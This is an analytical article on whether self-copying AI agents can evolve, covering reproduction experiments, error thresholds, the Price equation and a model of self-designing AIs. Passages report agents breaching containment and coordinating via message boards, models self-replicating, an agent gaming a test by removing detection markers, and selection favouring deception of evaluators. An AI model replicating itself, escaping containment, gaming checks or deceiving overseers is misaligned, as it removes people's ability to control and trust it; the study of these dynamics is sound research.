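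When the soup began with texts in several languages and included all three models, it soon became entirely English because TinyDolphin answered in English whatever language it read. This bias in rewriting was enough to cause the change without natural selection, even if English texts were copied no more often than German ones. The soup had variation and a good deal of inheritance, but the experiment doesn't separate selection from this kind of bias. Stenzel and colleagues left a full study of the soup's evolution to later work with larger populations.

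### Behaviour that spread on a message board

The largest known case of agents influencing one another through text is the July 2026 incident in which agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered they could leave messages in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

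The agents themselves were not evolving. They behaved differently from one another, but OpenAI launched all of them, and an agent that joined the attack left no more copies of itself than one that stayed out. However much its behaviour changes, a population like this does not meet Lewontin's conditions because its members do not reproduce.

The practices on the board come closer to meeting them. Agents posted some messages in topic folders from early on, but the board's main list still grew very long. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the earlier attempt, made its own mailbox, which did attract messages, and the idea spread. One agent inspected somebody else's mailbox, reasoned that it would be shorter to read than the whole board, and made its own, which eventually held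 124 entries.

That history includes variation (list or mailbox) and inheritance (an agent reads about a practice and adopts it). The practices also spread at different rates, and the copying agent's reasoning suggests that usefulness was part of the cause. It can't have been the only cause, since the failed mailbox offered the same advantage, and timing and luck also mattered. The practices therefore loosely meet all three conditions, but there is only weak evidence that selection explains much of the difference in how they spread.

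As with the spiral personas, copying is hard to distinguish from independent invention. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same model, so many could have had the same idea without reading it. Wijk and colleagues could identify an early case of clear copying only because they had the agents' written reasoning, and they searched most of it with AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

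Some practices outlasted the agents that started them. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Others carried on, and on 13 July some of them began signing messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another. A later group of agents, which had never run at the same time as the earlier ones, found the board and inherited the practice through the notes left there.

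Deleting the notes ends that line of descent, but not necessarily the behaviour. OpenAI replaced the software store on 6 July and, by its own account, erased all the messages that earlier agents had left there. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had set up two message boards in the replacement.

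## Variation and inheritance: how one copy comes to differ from another

Notes and prompts change easily as agents pass them on, but a computer copies a model's weights exactly. Most self-copying in tests so far has involved copying weights, so Hintze's argument that exact copies cannot evolve applies to it.

The argument applies to a whole lineage only if the weights and the rest of the agent stay the same from one copy to the next, and neither is likely to stay the same for long.

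### Where heritable differences come from

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and every later copy of those weights carries the change. In the persona experiment, 50 conversations were enough to shift what an ordinary GPT-4o preferred to be. Researchers have also merged the weights of different models and bred small adapters on top of a model whose own weights stay fixed.

Editing the prompt or the scaffold takes far fewer resources. The Toronto worm did this when it deleted a faulty check from its own code. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes research systems built around such edits. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents modify their own code, a test scores the results, and the successful versions become the starting point for further changes.

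Memory makes copies differ even when nobody edits anything. If an agent copies itself on Monday and again on Friday, the second copy starts with four more days of notes, even though both are faithful copies of the agent at the time.

An agent may also have to shrink its model to fit a smaller machine. In November 2026 the company PrismML published a version of Qwen3.8 27B that takes up 5.9 gigabytes, according to HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される*. The original takes up about 54 gigabytes. This kind of compression stores each weight less precisely, and the smaller version scores below the original on tests. Copies of the compressed model inherit this loss, because the file no longer contains the information needed to restore the original.

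Deliberate redesign can replace whole components. In Palisade's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen's weights instead of its own. The new agent could then pass the Qwen model on to its own copies.

Finally, an agent can take useful code or text from an unrelated lineage. Biologists call this horizontal transfer. The mailboxes on the OpenAI agents' message board spread roughly this way. Horizontal transfer can combine improvements that arose in separate lineages, so no single lineage has to develop them all.

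Copying errors matter less for ordinary files, although they have occasionally produced new variants of computer viruses. But language models can also copy a text by writing it out again, one token at a time, and they make mistakes when they do. Hintze used experiments to explore what evolution would look like if models reproduced this way.

### A model that writes out its own genome

Hintze distinguishes five ways a language model could reproduce. Earlier work had demonstrated one of them, copying weight files, and he tested three of the other four.

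| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | Multiplies but cannot evolve |
| Write out a genome that trains a new model | The text of the genome | Mistakes in writing it out | Evolves, in very small models |
| Copy the weights with random changes | The altered weights | Changes made by the parent's program | Dies out, stops changing or improves a little |
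| Teach a new model from the parent's output | The genome and some of the parent's knowledge | Mistakes in writing it out | Passes on the genome well but the knowledge poorly |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune the copy | The weights and a collection of training texts | Changes to the texts | Not tested |

The genome in the second row is a short computer program, 1,791 bytes long in the simplest version. The parent model receives the prompt "Let there be life!" and writes the program. When run, the program builds a new model with random weights and trains it on the program's own text until the model can reproduce that text. The new model then receives the same prompt and writes the genome for the next generation.

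The genome therefore serves both as instructions to follow and as text to copy, like the tape in von Neumann's design. The surrounding software runs each program and prompts each model, but it never edits a genome. It also cuts the models off from the network and from their parents' files, so only the written text can reach the next generation.

Mistakes arise because the model picks each character at random according to the probabilities it has learned, so even a well-trained model occasionally picks an unlikely one. Hintze followed the simplest genome for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. The numbers of exact copies were 14, 15 and 14. The other 17 offspring all failed to reproduce. In one, "offspring.model" had turned into "ox.tering.model", so the program saved the new model under a name that the software didn't look for.

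A copy with a fatal mistake leaves no descendants, so these offspring couldn't show whether mutations are inherited. Hintze therefore added 1,027 bytes of comments, where a mistake does no damage. The inherited misspelling "evs." arose in those comments.

The models that reproduce in this experiment are tiny, with at most 1.2 million weights, and none of them wrote its own genome. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first one. When Hintze asked nine leading models to write one, five produced a genome that worked for at least two generations. Two open models of about 30 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 smaller models he ran on his own computers did. A provider's filter blocked the request to Opus 5.5, although that model, working as a coding assistant, had written all the study's other genomes.

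### How many mistakes a lineage can survive

A long text offers more chances for mistakes than a short one. If u is the chance of a mistake at each byte and L is the length in bytes, the chance of a perfect copy is

Q = (1 − u)ᴸ ≈ e⁻ᵘᴸ.

Suppose every mistake is fatal and each parent makes R copies on average, of which a fraction Q are perfect. The lineage can then keep going only if R × Q is greater than 1, meaning that each parent leaves more than one perfect copy on average.

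The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the general version of this limit in 1971. When some mutants survive, the ratio of the number of copies the original makes to the number its mutants make replaces R. If that ratio times Q falls below 1, the population may survive, but the original text disappears among its altered copies. The error threshold is the copying error rate above which selection can no longer preserve the original text.

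The following figures are calculated from Hintze's data and do not appear in his study. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact, so Q is about 0.72. For a genome of 1,791 bytes, this means about 1.9 mistakes per 10,000 bytes. Since all the observed mistakes were fatal, each parent has to make more than 1/0.72, or about 1.4, copies on average for the lineage to persist. With only 60 offspring, the true requirement could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 1.7. The error rate counts each place where copying went wrong as one mistake, even if several characters there are wrong, as in "Ox.tering", which has four.

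At the same error rate, a parent that makes two copies could sustain a genome of at most 3,700 bytes, and one that makes 20 could sustain about 16,000. The text files of an OpenClaw agent total about 50,000 bytes. If the agent rewrote them at that error rate, only about one copy in 11,000 would have no errors.

Such agents are still possible, because an agent can duplicate its files with an ordinary copy command. Even if a large model retyped them, it would probably make far fewer mistakes than Hintze's tiny models. Prose also tolerates errors better than code does. A prompt with a misspelled word usually still works, whereas a program with a misspelled file name may not run. The threshold is a serious limit mainly for agents that rewrite their own code without testing it.

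### Selection favours accurate copying

To see whether a poor copier could improve, Hintze needed mutations that would alter it without destroying it. He moved the settings that control training, such as the size of the new model, into 48 comment lines. A small decoder reads these lines and adds up their effects. A mistake in one of the lines cannot crash the program and usually changes a setting only slightly.

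He then chose settings so poor that only 5.5 per cent of offspring were exact copies. Each of 100 such models received the same amount of computing, which it had to use for its own training first and could then use to produce offspring. The original had enough left for 24 offspring, of which about 1.3 would be exact copies, barely enough to sustain it. In the next three generations, only 7 to 12 of the 100 models worked.

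Two mutations rescued the population. Each deleted a line break, which fused two comment lines into one that the decoder could no longer read. Losing those lines made the network slightly wider in one case and more than doubled its learning rate in the other. A model with both mutations made 21 exact copies out of 25. By the sixteenth generation, 92 per cent of copies were exact, and every working model descended from the one with both mutations. Accuracy spread without any reward from the software, because accurate copiers had more offspring that worked.

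Selection did not preserve parts of the genome that had no effect on reproduction. Hintze gave a separate lineage 100 facts that the model could answer questions about, but selected only for efficient and reliable copying. After 300 steps, mistakes had altered 26 facts and the model could answer 84 of the questions. Another lineage carried a short story, which shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 and lost its title. An agent's safety instructions could presumably decay in the same way if its copies retyped them and ignoring them did not affect reproduction.

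In the most successful lineage, 64 letters of the genome controlled a simple player that had to learn to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. At each step the software made 20 offspring and kept the best player that could still reproduce. The first player scored 47.5 per cent, no better than chance. By step 107, after an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor, the lineage had a perfect player.

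It learned so quickly because Hintze had built in a source of useful variation. The training program scrambled about four of the 64 letters in each generation and left the rest of the genome alone, so offspring could try new ways of playing without risking the code they needed to reproduce. But at step 97 a mutation damaged the scrambler, which could no longer write three of its twelve letters.

### Random changes to the weights

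In the third row of the table, the roles are reversed, so the offspring inherits the weights and the text that the model writes is only a tool. That text is a program that loads the parent's weights, changes a few at random and saves the result as the offspring. The program also includes the controller for the falling-blocks game, so a change to the weights can improve play by changing the controller that the model writes.

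Hintze ran 400 populations of 100 models each, at four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. The working models improved on average from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 per cent and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage built up faster than selection could remove it.

Twelve of the populations at that rate survived because they stopped mutating. In all of them, a change to the weights had caused the model to write the characters "#0" in the middle of the line that alters the weights. Python ignores whatever follows a "#", so the program then saved the weights unchanged. A model with this mutation had no defective offspring, so its copies displaced all the rivals that still mutated, and the population stopped evolving.

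Hintze tried to prevent this by giving exact copies a fitness of zero, but all 80 populations he ran under this rule died out. He argues that the problem may be general. Selection tends to favour lower mutation rates in living things too, but no organism can copy its genes perfectly. Because a program can copy itself perfectly, a lineage of self-copying models may stop evolving.

The result is persuasive for random changes to the weights of very small models, but less so for large ones, because Hintze's models had an unusually fragile task. Each had to write out more than 1,400 bytes of working code using only 10,761 weights, and almost any weight change that altered the text broke the code. A large model can tolerate much more change to its weights, as the compressed Qwen3.8 27B shows. It also doesn't need to write out a copying program when the operating system already has one.

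An agent that copies its weights exactly but keeps revising its notes protects the weights, which break easily, and leaves the more adaptable notes free to vary. In that respect it is more like the lineage that learned to catch blocks than the twelve lineages that froze.

### Teaching a real model's knowledge to its offspring

Hintze also tried reproduction with an ordinary language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million weights. Its knowledge is far too extensive to write into a genome, so the offspring had to learn from its parent. The parent produced a large amount of text, and a new model, starting from random weights, learned from that text to predict the same next words as the parent. At intervals the new model also practised writing out the genome, which contained the program for repeating the process.

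The child inherited the genome much better than the parent's knowledge. After about a billion tokens of teaching, most of the genomes it wrote would work, but after two billion it had recovered only about a third of the parent's lead over guessing on seven standard tests. If guessing gave 25 per cent and the parent scored 55, such a child would score about 35. The actual child did worst on material unlike the text the parent produces unprompted, and Hintze expects each further generation to lose more.

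Making that child took about two days on a data-centre processor, at a rental cost of $100 to $200. Producing 100 better-taught children on one high-end gaming card would take about four and a half years. By contrast, the parent's weight file is about 1.2 gigabytes, and a slow home connection could upload an exact copy in 16 minutes. An agent would therefore have little reason to produce capable offspring by teaching them from scratch.

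The remaining possibility is to copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on texts that the lineage inherits and revises. Hintze considers this the most plausible route for large models but didn't test it. He would call it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution. The French naturalist Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. The process could still be evolution by natural selection under Lewontin's and Godfrey-Smith's definitions, since neither requires the differences to arise by chance.

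### Notes passed down five generations

Lamarckian inheritance can also work without fine-tuning. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models with up to 30 billion weights can do many of the separate steps of self-copying but make mistakes when combining them. Advice from an earlier attempt might help a model avoid those mistakes.

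Digital Trends reports that in one test, instances of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, read notes left by earlier instances, and their success rate rose from 45 per cent to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The article compares this to Lamarck's theory, because a parent can pass on prompts, code and notes that it has improved during its own run.

An increase of this size could decide whether a lineage survives. Suppose an agent attempts two copies before it shuts down, and the two percentages are its chances of completing each copy. At 45 per cent, it leaves 0.9 copies on average and its lineage shrinks, while at 84 per cent it leaves about 1.7 and the lineage grows. The example overstates the number of copies, because a full copy also requires success at other stages.

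The notes' contribution to the improvement is harder to judge, because Digital Trends doesn't name the exact task or the number of attempts and mentions no comparison group. Luck is an unlikely explanation unless there were very few attempts, since even with 20 per generation, chance alone would seldom produce such a gap. A comparison group working without notes would help show whether something else, such as easier tasks or more time, was helping the later generations. If nothing else was, that group's success rate should stay near 45 per cent.

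The increase looks like accumulated learning rather than selection. Selection would require agents with better notes to leave more successors than agents with worse ones, and nothing in the published account suggests that they did. A single agent that kept a notebook through five attempts might have improved just as much. The researchers could test this by giving one agent the same total time. If it did equally well, the notes would explain the gain, and dividing the work into generations would have added nothing.

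However, selection could build on this kind of learning. If several lineages kept separate notes, and the lineages with the most useful notes produced the most working copies, those notes would become more common. Useless or mistaken advice in the same files could spread with them.

### Blind mutation and directed change

Hintze's mutations were blind, meaning that a copying mistake was no more likely to occur where it would help. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its code makes a directed change. Lo and Zhao built a mathematical model to compare how quickly a population adapts with and without directed changes.

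In their model, the environment is in one of two states in each generation, the first with probability p. Every individual chooses one of two actions, and only those whose action suits the state have offspring. A lineage in which everybody chooses the same action grows fast for a while and dies out as soon as the other state occurs. Over the long run, a lineage does best if the share f of its members who choose the first action equals p. If f is slightly off, the growth lost per generation is about

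(f − p)² / 2p(1 − p),

so twice the error costs about four times as much growth.

Lo and Zhao then change p from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment, and the rest behave as before. In the Darwinian version, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the well-suited lineage outgrows the others. In the Lamarckian version, the badly suited lineage also learns. Each generation, it closes a fixed fraction λ of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the well-suited behaviour, and passes the improvement on.

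The agent-directed version adds a search. In each generation, an agent tries n variants of its behaviour, and an outside evaluator picks the best. Each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. Learning then closes some of what is left, so that

new gap = (1 − λ)(1 − ρU) × old gap,

where U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, Lo and Zhao calculated how long each kind of population takes to remove 99 per cent of the lost growth. The Darwinian population needs 145 generations and the Lamarckian one 22. Agent-directed search takes 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten.

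Much of the Darwinian delay occurs because the well-suited lineage starts out rare. By the model's formula for rare types, it takes about 114 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to a substantial share. Learning avoids that wait because the whole population can improve at once. In the long run, though, learning beats selection in this example only if it closes more than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation.

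The design of the comparison also favours directed change. The model has no mutation, so the Darwinian population can never produce a better type than it started with. Every variant an agent tries is an improvement, whereas real agents sometimes make their code worse. The figures are better read as showing how much reliable learning helps than as a forecast for actual agents.

Each additional variant helps less than the one before. If a single variant could in principle close the whole gap, speed would keep rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of variants. If each variant can close at most half the gap, even an unlimited number can't close more than half per generation. In the example above, one well-chosen change per generation that reliably closed half the gap would need only three generations, while ten random variants per generation would need more.

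Many variants are therefore worth trying when an agent can't tell in advance which change will work, when a test can tell afterwards, and when tests are cheap. Lo and Zhao give a formula for the cost of adapting,

(1 + cn) / (adaptation rate with n variants),

where c is the cost of trying one variant, compared with the cost of a round of learning. Applied to their example, the formula favours three variants per generation if each costs a tenth as much as the learning. If each costs more than about 0.4 times as much, a single variant is cheapest, and above about 2.9 times it is cheaper not to search at all. An agent that can run its tests in parallel and doesn't pay for the computing might sensibly try far more.

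All of this assumes that the evaluator rewards the right thing. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, and find that more variants bring the agent to that target sooner. They cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which one agent got a perfect score on a test for false claims about using tools by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

In the model, selection eventually corrects the error because it depends on how many offspring survive, not on the evaluator's assessment. But the correction is slow when the wrong target is close to the right one. If the evaluator in the example aimed for 0.55 instead of 0.60, the well-suited lineage would grow only about half a per cent faster per generation than the misguided one. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the well-suited lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half of the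 population.

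## Selection: the mathematics of which copies multiply

The arithmetic behind the slow correction in Lo and Zhao's example applies to any two kinds of agent that copy themselves exactly. Each generation, the ratio of their numbers is multiplied by the ratio of their fitnesses. A kind that starts at 1 per cent of the population reaches half of it in about 920 generations if its fitness is 0.5 per cent higher than its rival's, and in about 48 if it is 10 per cent higher. Real populations contain more than two kinds, and some copies differ from their parents, so biologists use a more general model.

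### Shares, fitnesses and offspring

Harris (2026) sets out this selection-mutation model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* before adapting it to AI. Each kind i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has a fitness fᵢ, the average number of copies that one member leaves per generation. In a table of probabilities Q, the entry Qⱼᵢ is the chance that a copy made by kind i belongs to kind j. If copying is exact, Qᵢᵢ is 1 for every kind and all other entries are 0.

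To find the share of kind j in the next generation, add up the copies of kind j that all the kinds produce and divide by the total:

new xⱼ = Σᵢ Qⱼᵢ fᵢ xᵢ / f̄, where f̄ = Σᵢ fᵢ xᵢ.

Here f̄ is the mean fitness of the population. The total number of agents can grow or shrink without affecting the shares, as long as whatever limits it, such as a shortage of servers, affects all kinds equally.

Take an invented population of slow, medium and fast agents with fitnesses of 1, 1.2 and 1.5. At first, 60 per cent are slow, 30 per cent medium and 10 per cent fast, so mean fitness is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.11. With exact copying, the rule gives these results:

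| Generation | Slow | Medium | Fast | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 1.110 |
| 1 | 54.1% | 32.4% | 13.5% | 1.132 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 22.6% | 70.1% | 1.396 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.3% | 96.5% | 1.489 |

The medium agents' share grows at first because their fitness is above average. It peaks at 36 per cent after four generations and then shrinks, because by then the mean fitness has risen above theirs, which stays at 1.2.

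The model assumes that fitness stays constant, which is often doubtful. An agent that runs on one type of weakly protected server becomes less fit as its copies fill those servers.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price found a way to split any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it in a few lines. Let zᵢ be the value of some trait in kind i, such as the length of its notes, and let zᵢ′ be the average value among the copies that kind i makes. After one generation, a fraction xᵢfᵢ/f̄ of the population descends from kind i, so the new average is Σᵢ (xᵢfᵢ/f̄)zᵢ′. The old average was Σᵢ xᵢzᵢ. Subtract the old average from the new one, then add and subtract Σᵢ (xᵢfᵢ/f̄)zᵢ, and the result is

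change in average z = Σᵢ xᵢ(fᵢ/f̄ − 1)zᵢ + Σᵢ (xᵢfᵢ/f̄)(zᵢ′ − zᵢ).

The left-hand sum, the selection part, is the change in the average trait due to some agents leaving more copies than others. It equals Cov(f, z)/f̄, the covariance between fitness and the trait divided by mean fitness, and it is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The right-hand sum, the transmission part, is the change due to copies differing from their parents.

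A trait can spread without helping an agent multiply. Suppose that only the fast agents in the example delete their activity logs. Even if deleting logs has no effect on copying, the share of agents that delete their logs rises from 10 to 13.5 per cent in one generation, because those agents multiply quickly for some other reason.

A mutation that gives no advantage can still spread if it is copied along with one that does, which biologists call hitchhiking. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) reports probable cases among 1,000 small neural networks, each of which learned to copy a 100-bit description of its own design. Over 6,000 generations, 24 mutations spread through the whole population, eight of which did not change the program that the description encoded.

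The transmission part covers learning and deliberate rewriting as well as copying mistakes. It includes TinyDolphin's rewriting of every text in English and, most likely, the gains from inherited notes in Zhou and Freeman's test.

For a single trait, the selection part of the Price equation equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. For a given slope, doubling the variance therefore doubles the change in the trait's average. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025), Frank shows that common training methods have the same form: they change a model's weights in proportion to the slope of its performance, with a scaling factor in place of the variance.

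The Price equation is true by definition, so critics call it a tautology. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Frank quotes, compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank agrees that it is true by definition but holds that its value lies in separating selection from everything else. The equation can't forecast many generations ahead by itself, because the covariance changes as the shares change, and calculating the new shares requires the full model.

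It is more useful for analysing past changes. An investigator with records of which agent copied which could calculate both parts and see whether a trait had spread by selection or by rewriting. Nobody has such records for the spiral personas.

### Fisher's theorem

If the trait is fitness itself and copying is exact, the transmission part is zero. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so

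change in f̄ = Var(f)/f̄.

In the example, the variance is 0.6 × 0.11² + 0.3 × 0.09² + 0.1 × 0.39² = 0.0249. Dividing by the mean fitness, 1.11, gives 0.022, the rise from 1.110 to 1.132 in the table. Since a variance is never negative, mean fitness can't fall under these conditions. It keeps rising until only the fittest of the original kinds is left, and stops at 1.5 because selection alone doesn't create anything fitter.

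This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. He wrote that fitness increases at a rate "equal to its genetic variance in fitness at that time". *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) notes that Fisher insisted his theorem was exact and general, although it holds only under narrow assumptions as a claim about the total change in fitness. Price resolved this by reading it as a claim about only the part of that change caused by selection. If security teams make it harder for every agent to survive and copy itself, mean fitness may fall even while selection is pushing it up.

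### Why the fastest copier can lose

Now suppose that copying a fast agent often goes wrong, and four in ten of its copies come out slow. The table Q then looks like this:

| Kind of copy | Slow parent | Medium parent | Fast parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Starting from the same shares as before, selection still adds 0.022 to mean fitness in the first generation, but the faulty copies subtract 0.027, so the mean falls from 1.110 to 1.105. A fast agent leaves 1.5 copies, of which only 0.9 are fast, while a medium agent leaves 1.2 medium copies. The medium agents therefore take over, and mean fitness settles at 1.2. The fast agents would outgrow them only if fewer than one in five of their copies were faulty.

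When mutations are common enough, slower-copying agents can outcompete faster ones even if they make just as many copying mistakes, as long as those mistakes do little harm. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". They picture fitness as the height of a landscape in which similar designs lie close together. A fast but fragile design sits on a tall, narrow peak, where most changes make its offspring less fit. A slower, sturdier design sits on a lower, broader peak, where offspring can vary without losing much fitness. The slower design can win even below the error threshold, the mutation rate at which a design disappears among its own altered copies.

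Harris gives a formula for the long-run growth factor of a population on one smooth peak:

λ = fₘₐₓ × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2),

where fₘₐₓ is the height of the peak, d is the number of directions in which designs can vary, and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. Take two directions, a peak of height 1.5 with ν = 0.2, and a broader peak of height 1.2 with ν = 0.02. The growth factors are 0.96 and 1.04, so the population on the tall peak shrinks while the other grows. If the variance of the mutations is ten times smaller, they are 1.30 and 1.15, and the tall peak wins.

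Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested whether slower copiers can beat faster ones at high mutation rates, using self-copying computer programs, in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). From each of 40 ancestors they evolved two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. The two programs in each of these pairs then competed at a range of mutation rates, and in all 12 pairs the slower program won once the rate was high enough.

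Viruses behave the same way. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues, 2007) compared two populations of an animal virus. One multiplied faster, but the paper estimates that an average harmful mutation reduced its fitness about seven times as much as the other's. The faster one won in ordinary cell cultures but lost when the researchers added enough of a drug that causes mutations.

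However, high mutation rates do not always favour the population on the flatter fitness peak. In the competitions simulated in *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies*, populations on steep peaks beat those on flat ones in every case but one, where the population on the steep peak was already close to its error threshold.

In Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, networks that classified images better received more offspring, but a mutation that improved classification could still make a network less fit. One such mutation moved part of a network from copying to classifying. Its accuracy rose from 93 to 96 per cent, but the share of its offspring that worked fell from over 99 per cent to 6. Shvartzman and Ram measure fitness by multiplying accuracy by this share, which makes the mutant about 15 times less fit than its parent. Over the whole experiment, the average number of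 mutations per copy fell from between 2 and 7 to 0.04, and fatal mutations became rarer.

The effect matters for AI agents only when their copies vary. An agent whose copies keep rewriting their instructions might outlast a rival that copies itself faster, if its instructions still work after careless editing.

### A tree of programs that design their successors

The biological model assumes a limited set of kinds, and the simplest versions assume that mutations are as likely in one direction as in the other. Neither assumption suits an AI that designs its successor, which might have little in common with its parent. Harris calculates that the number of programs that could fit in one terabyte has about 2.4 trillion digits. Almost all of them would crash or do nothing useful, but he expects a large number to be able to design successors.

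He therefore models AI evolution as an endlessly branching tree. Each program is a point on the tree, with branches leading to its possible successors, and no lineage returns to an earlier point. The table Q still gives the chance of each successor, but with infinitely many entries. People can't set those chances, because the successors a program proposes depend on how it works, but they control fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing they allocate to a program's descendants. They might base it on scores in well-defined tasks, or on their own judgement after talking to the programs and trying out their successors.

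Fitness does not have to rise in this set-up. If every program designs exactly one successor and each successor is worse than the last, the whole population deteriorates because there are no better variants to select. Harris admits that an intelligent designer seems unlikely to behave like this, but he points out that a temporary loss of fitness may be a necessary step towards later success. Shvartzman and Ram's damaged network is an example from a different model. One of its few working offspring undid the damage and carried three new mutations, all of which eventually spread through the population.

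### The lineage exponent

A program's own fitness is a poor guide to how large its lineage will eventually become. Suppose one program has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 and descendants with 1.5. The first program's lineage is three times as large as the second's after one generation, but smaller by the fourth.

Harris measures long-run success by the lineage exponent. Let Z(s) be the size of a program's lineage after s generations, starting from one copy. The lineage grows by a factor equal to its mean fitness in each generation, so Z(s) is the product of all those means. The lineage exponent is the growth factor per generation, averaged over an unlimited future:

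g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞.

Because the growth factors multiply, bad generations reduce long-run growth more than the average fitness suggests. A lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an average fitness of 2.5 but an exponent of 2. It grows more slowly than a lineage with a steady fitness of 2.2, which is about 2.6 times as large after ten generations. Some lineages fluctuate in ever longer cycles, so their growth never converges to a single exponent. Harris uses upper and lower limits for these.

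If one lineage's exponent is higher than the rest of the population's, its share of the population tends to 100 per cent. A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one better and one worse, and the change in fitness halves every generation. The first program has a fitness of 1, its successors have 1.5 and 0.5, and their successors have 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25.

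Only the line that improves at every step can approach the limit of 2. The program at 1.25 is fitter than the original, but one step in its line was not an improvement, so none of its descendants can exceed 1.5. Its lineage may multiply for a long time, but its share of the population eventually vanishes.

### Locked copies and the convergence result

Harris considered two conditions under which fitness might rise reliably. The weaker one requires every program to have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a successor no less fit than itself. This sets a lower bound on the lineage's long-run growth, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever.

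The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Harris proves that η-locking makes mean fitness converge to the highest reachable value, provided the fitness programs can reach has an upper limit. Almost the whole population ends up close to that value.

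The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 5 per cent. Even a program at the maximum has at most 1.9 unlocked successors on average, because at least one in twenty is locked. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, its locked copies multiply by 1.95 per generation and lose none to failed experiments. They outgrow all the unlocked programs and any locked ones with lower fitness. The same reasoning applies to 1.99, 1.999 and so on.

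Locked copies therefore take over the population. Hintze's lineages that stopped mutating also took over, but they never improved again. Harris's population keeps improving because he models it as a set of shares that can shrink indefinitely without reaching zero. Some unlocked programs therefore always remain to find better designs. Hintze had only 100 models per population, so the last one still mutating could disappear. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and if the best design is very hard to find, it could take longer than any real population would last.

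### When fitness or harm has no limit

Without an upper limit on fitness, locking does not keep bad programs rare. Harris imagines a line of programs whose fitness rises so fast that the newest one's offspring always outnumber all earlier programs. In this example, 5 per cent of those offspring are locked copies, 5 per cent continue the line, and 90 per cent have zero fitness. Programs with zero fitness therefore make up nearly nine-tenths of the population in every generation, even though mean fitness grows without limit. People could avoid this by limiting fitness through a cap on the computing that any program's descendants receive.

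Harris also treats the programs' total usefulness to people as the sum of what each running program contributes, weighted by its share. If usefulness varies smoothly with fitness and no program can do unlimited harm, expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness of programs with maximum fitness. That average may still be very low if people reward the wrong thing.

If harm has no limit, a good average at maximum fitness does not protect against a bad outcome. For example, if 9,999 programs each do one unit of good and one does a million units of damage, 99.99 per cent of the population is beneficial, but its total effect is −990,001. In Harris's extreme case, a program with zero fitness causes infinite damage, so any chance of such a program appearing, however small, makes the expected outcome infinitely bad. Harmful programs can also become more numerous in a growing population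 even as their share of it shrinks.

### Deception as a way to gain fitness

Harris's last result models programs that can deceive their evaluators. Each program's fitness is the sum of contributions from its genuine capability and its skill at deception. The two evolve independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. Under η-locking and with limited fitness, both contributions converge to their maximum, because that is where total fitness is highest.

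Any score that rises with both capability and deception is highest when both are at their maximum, provided that a program can reach both maximums at once. This result depends more on the two traits being independent than on the score being their sum.

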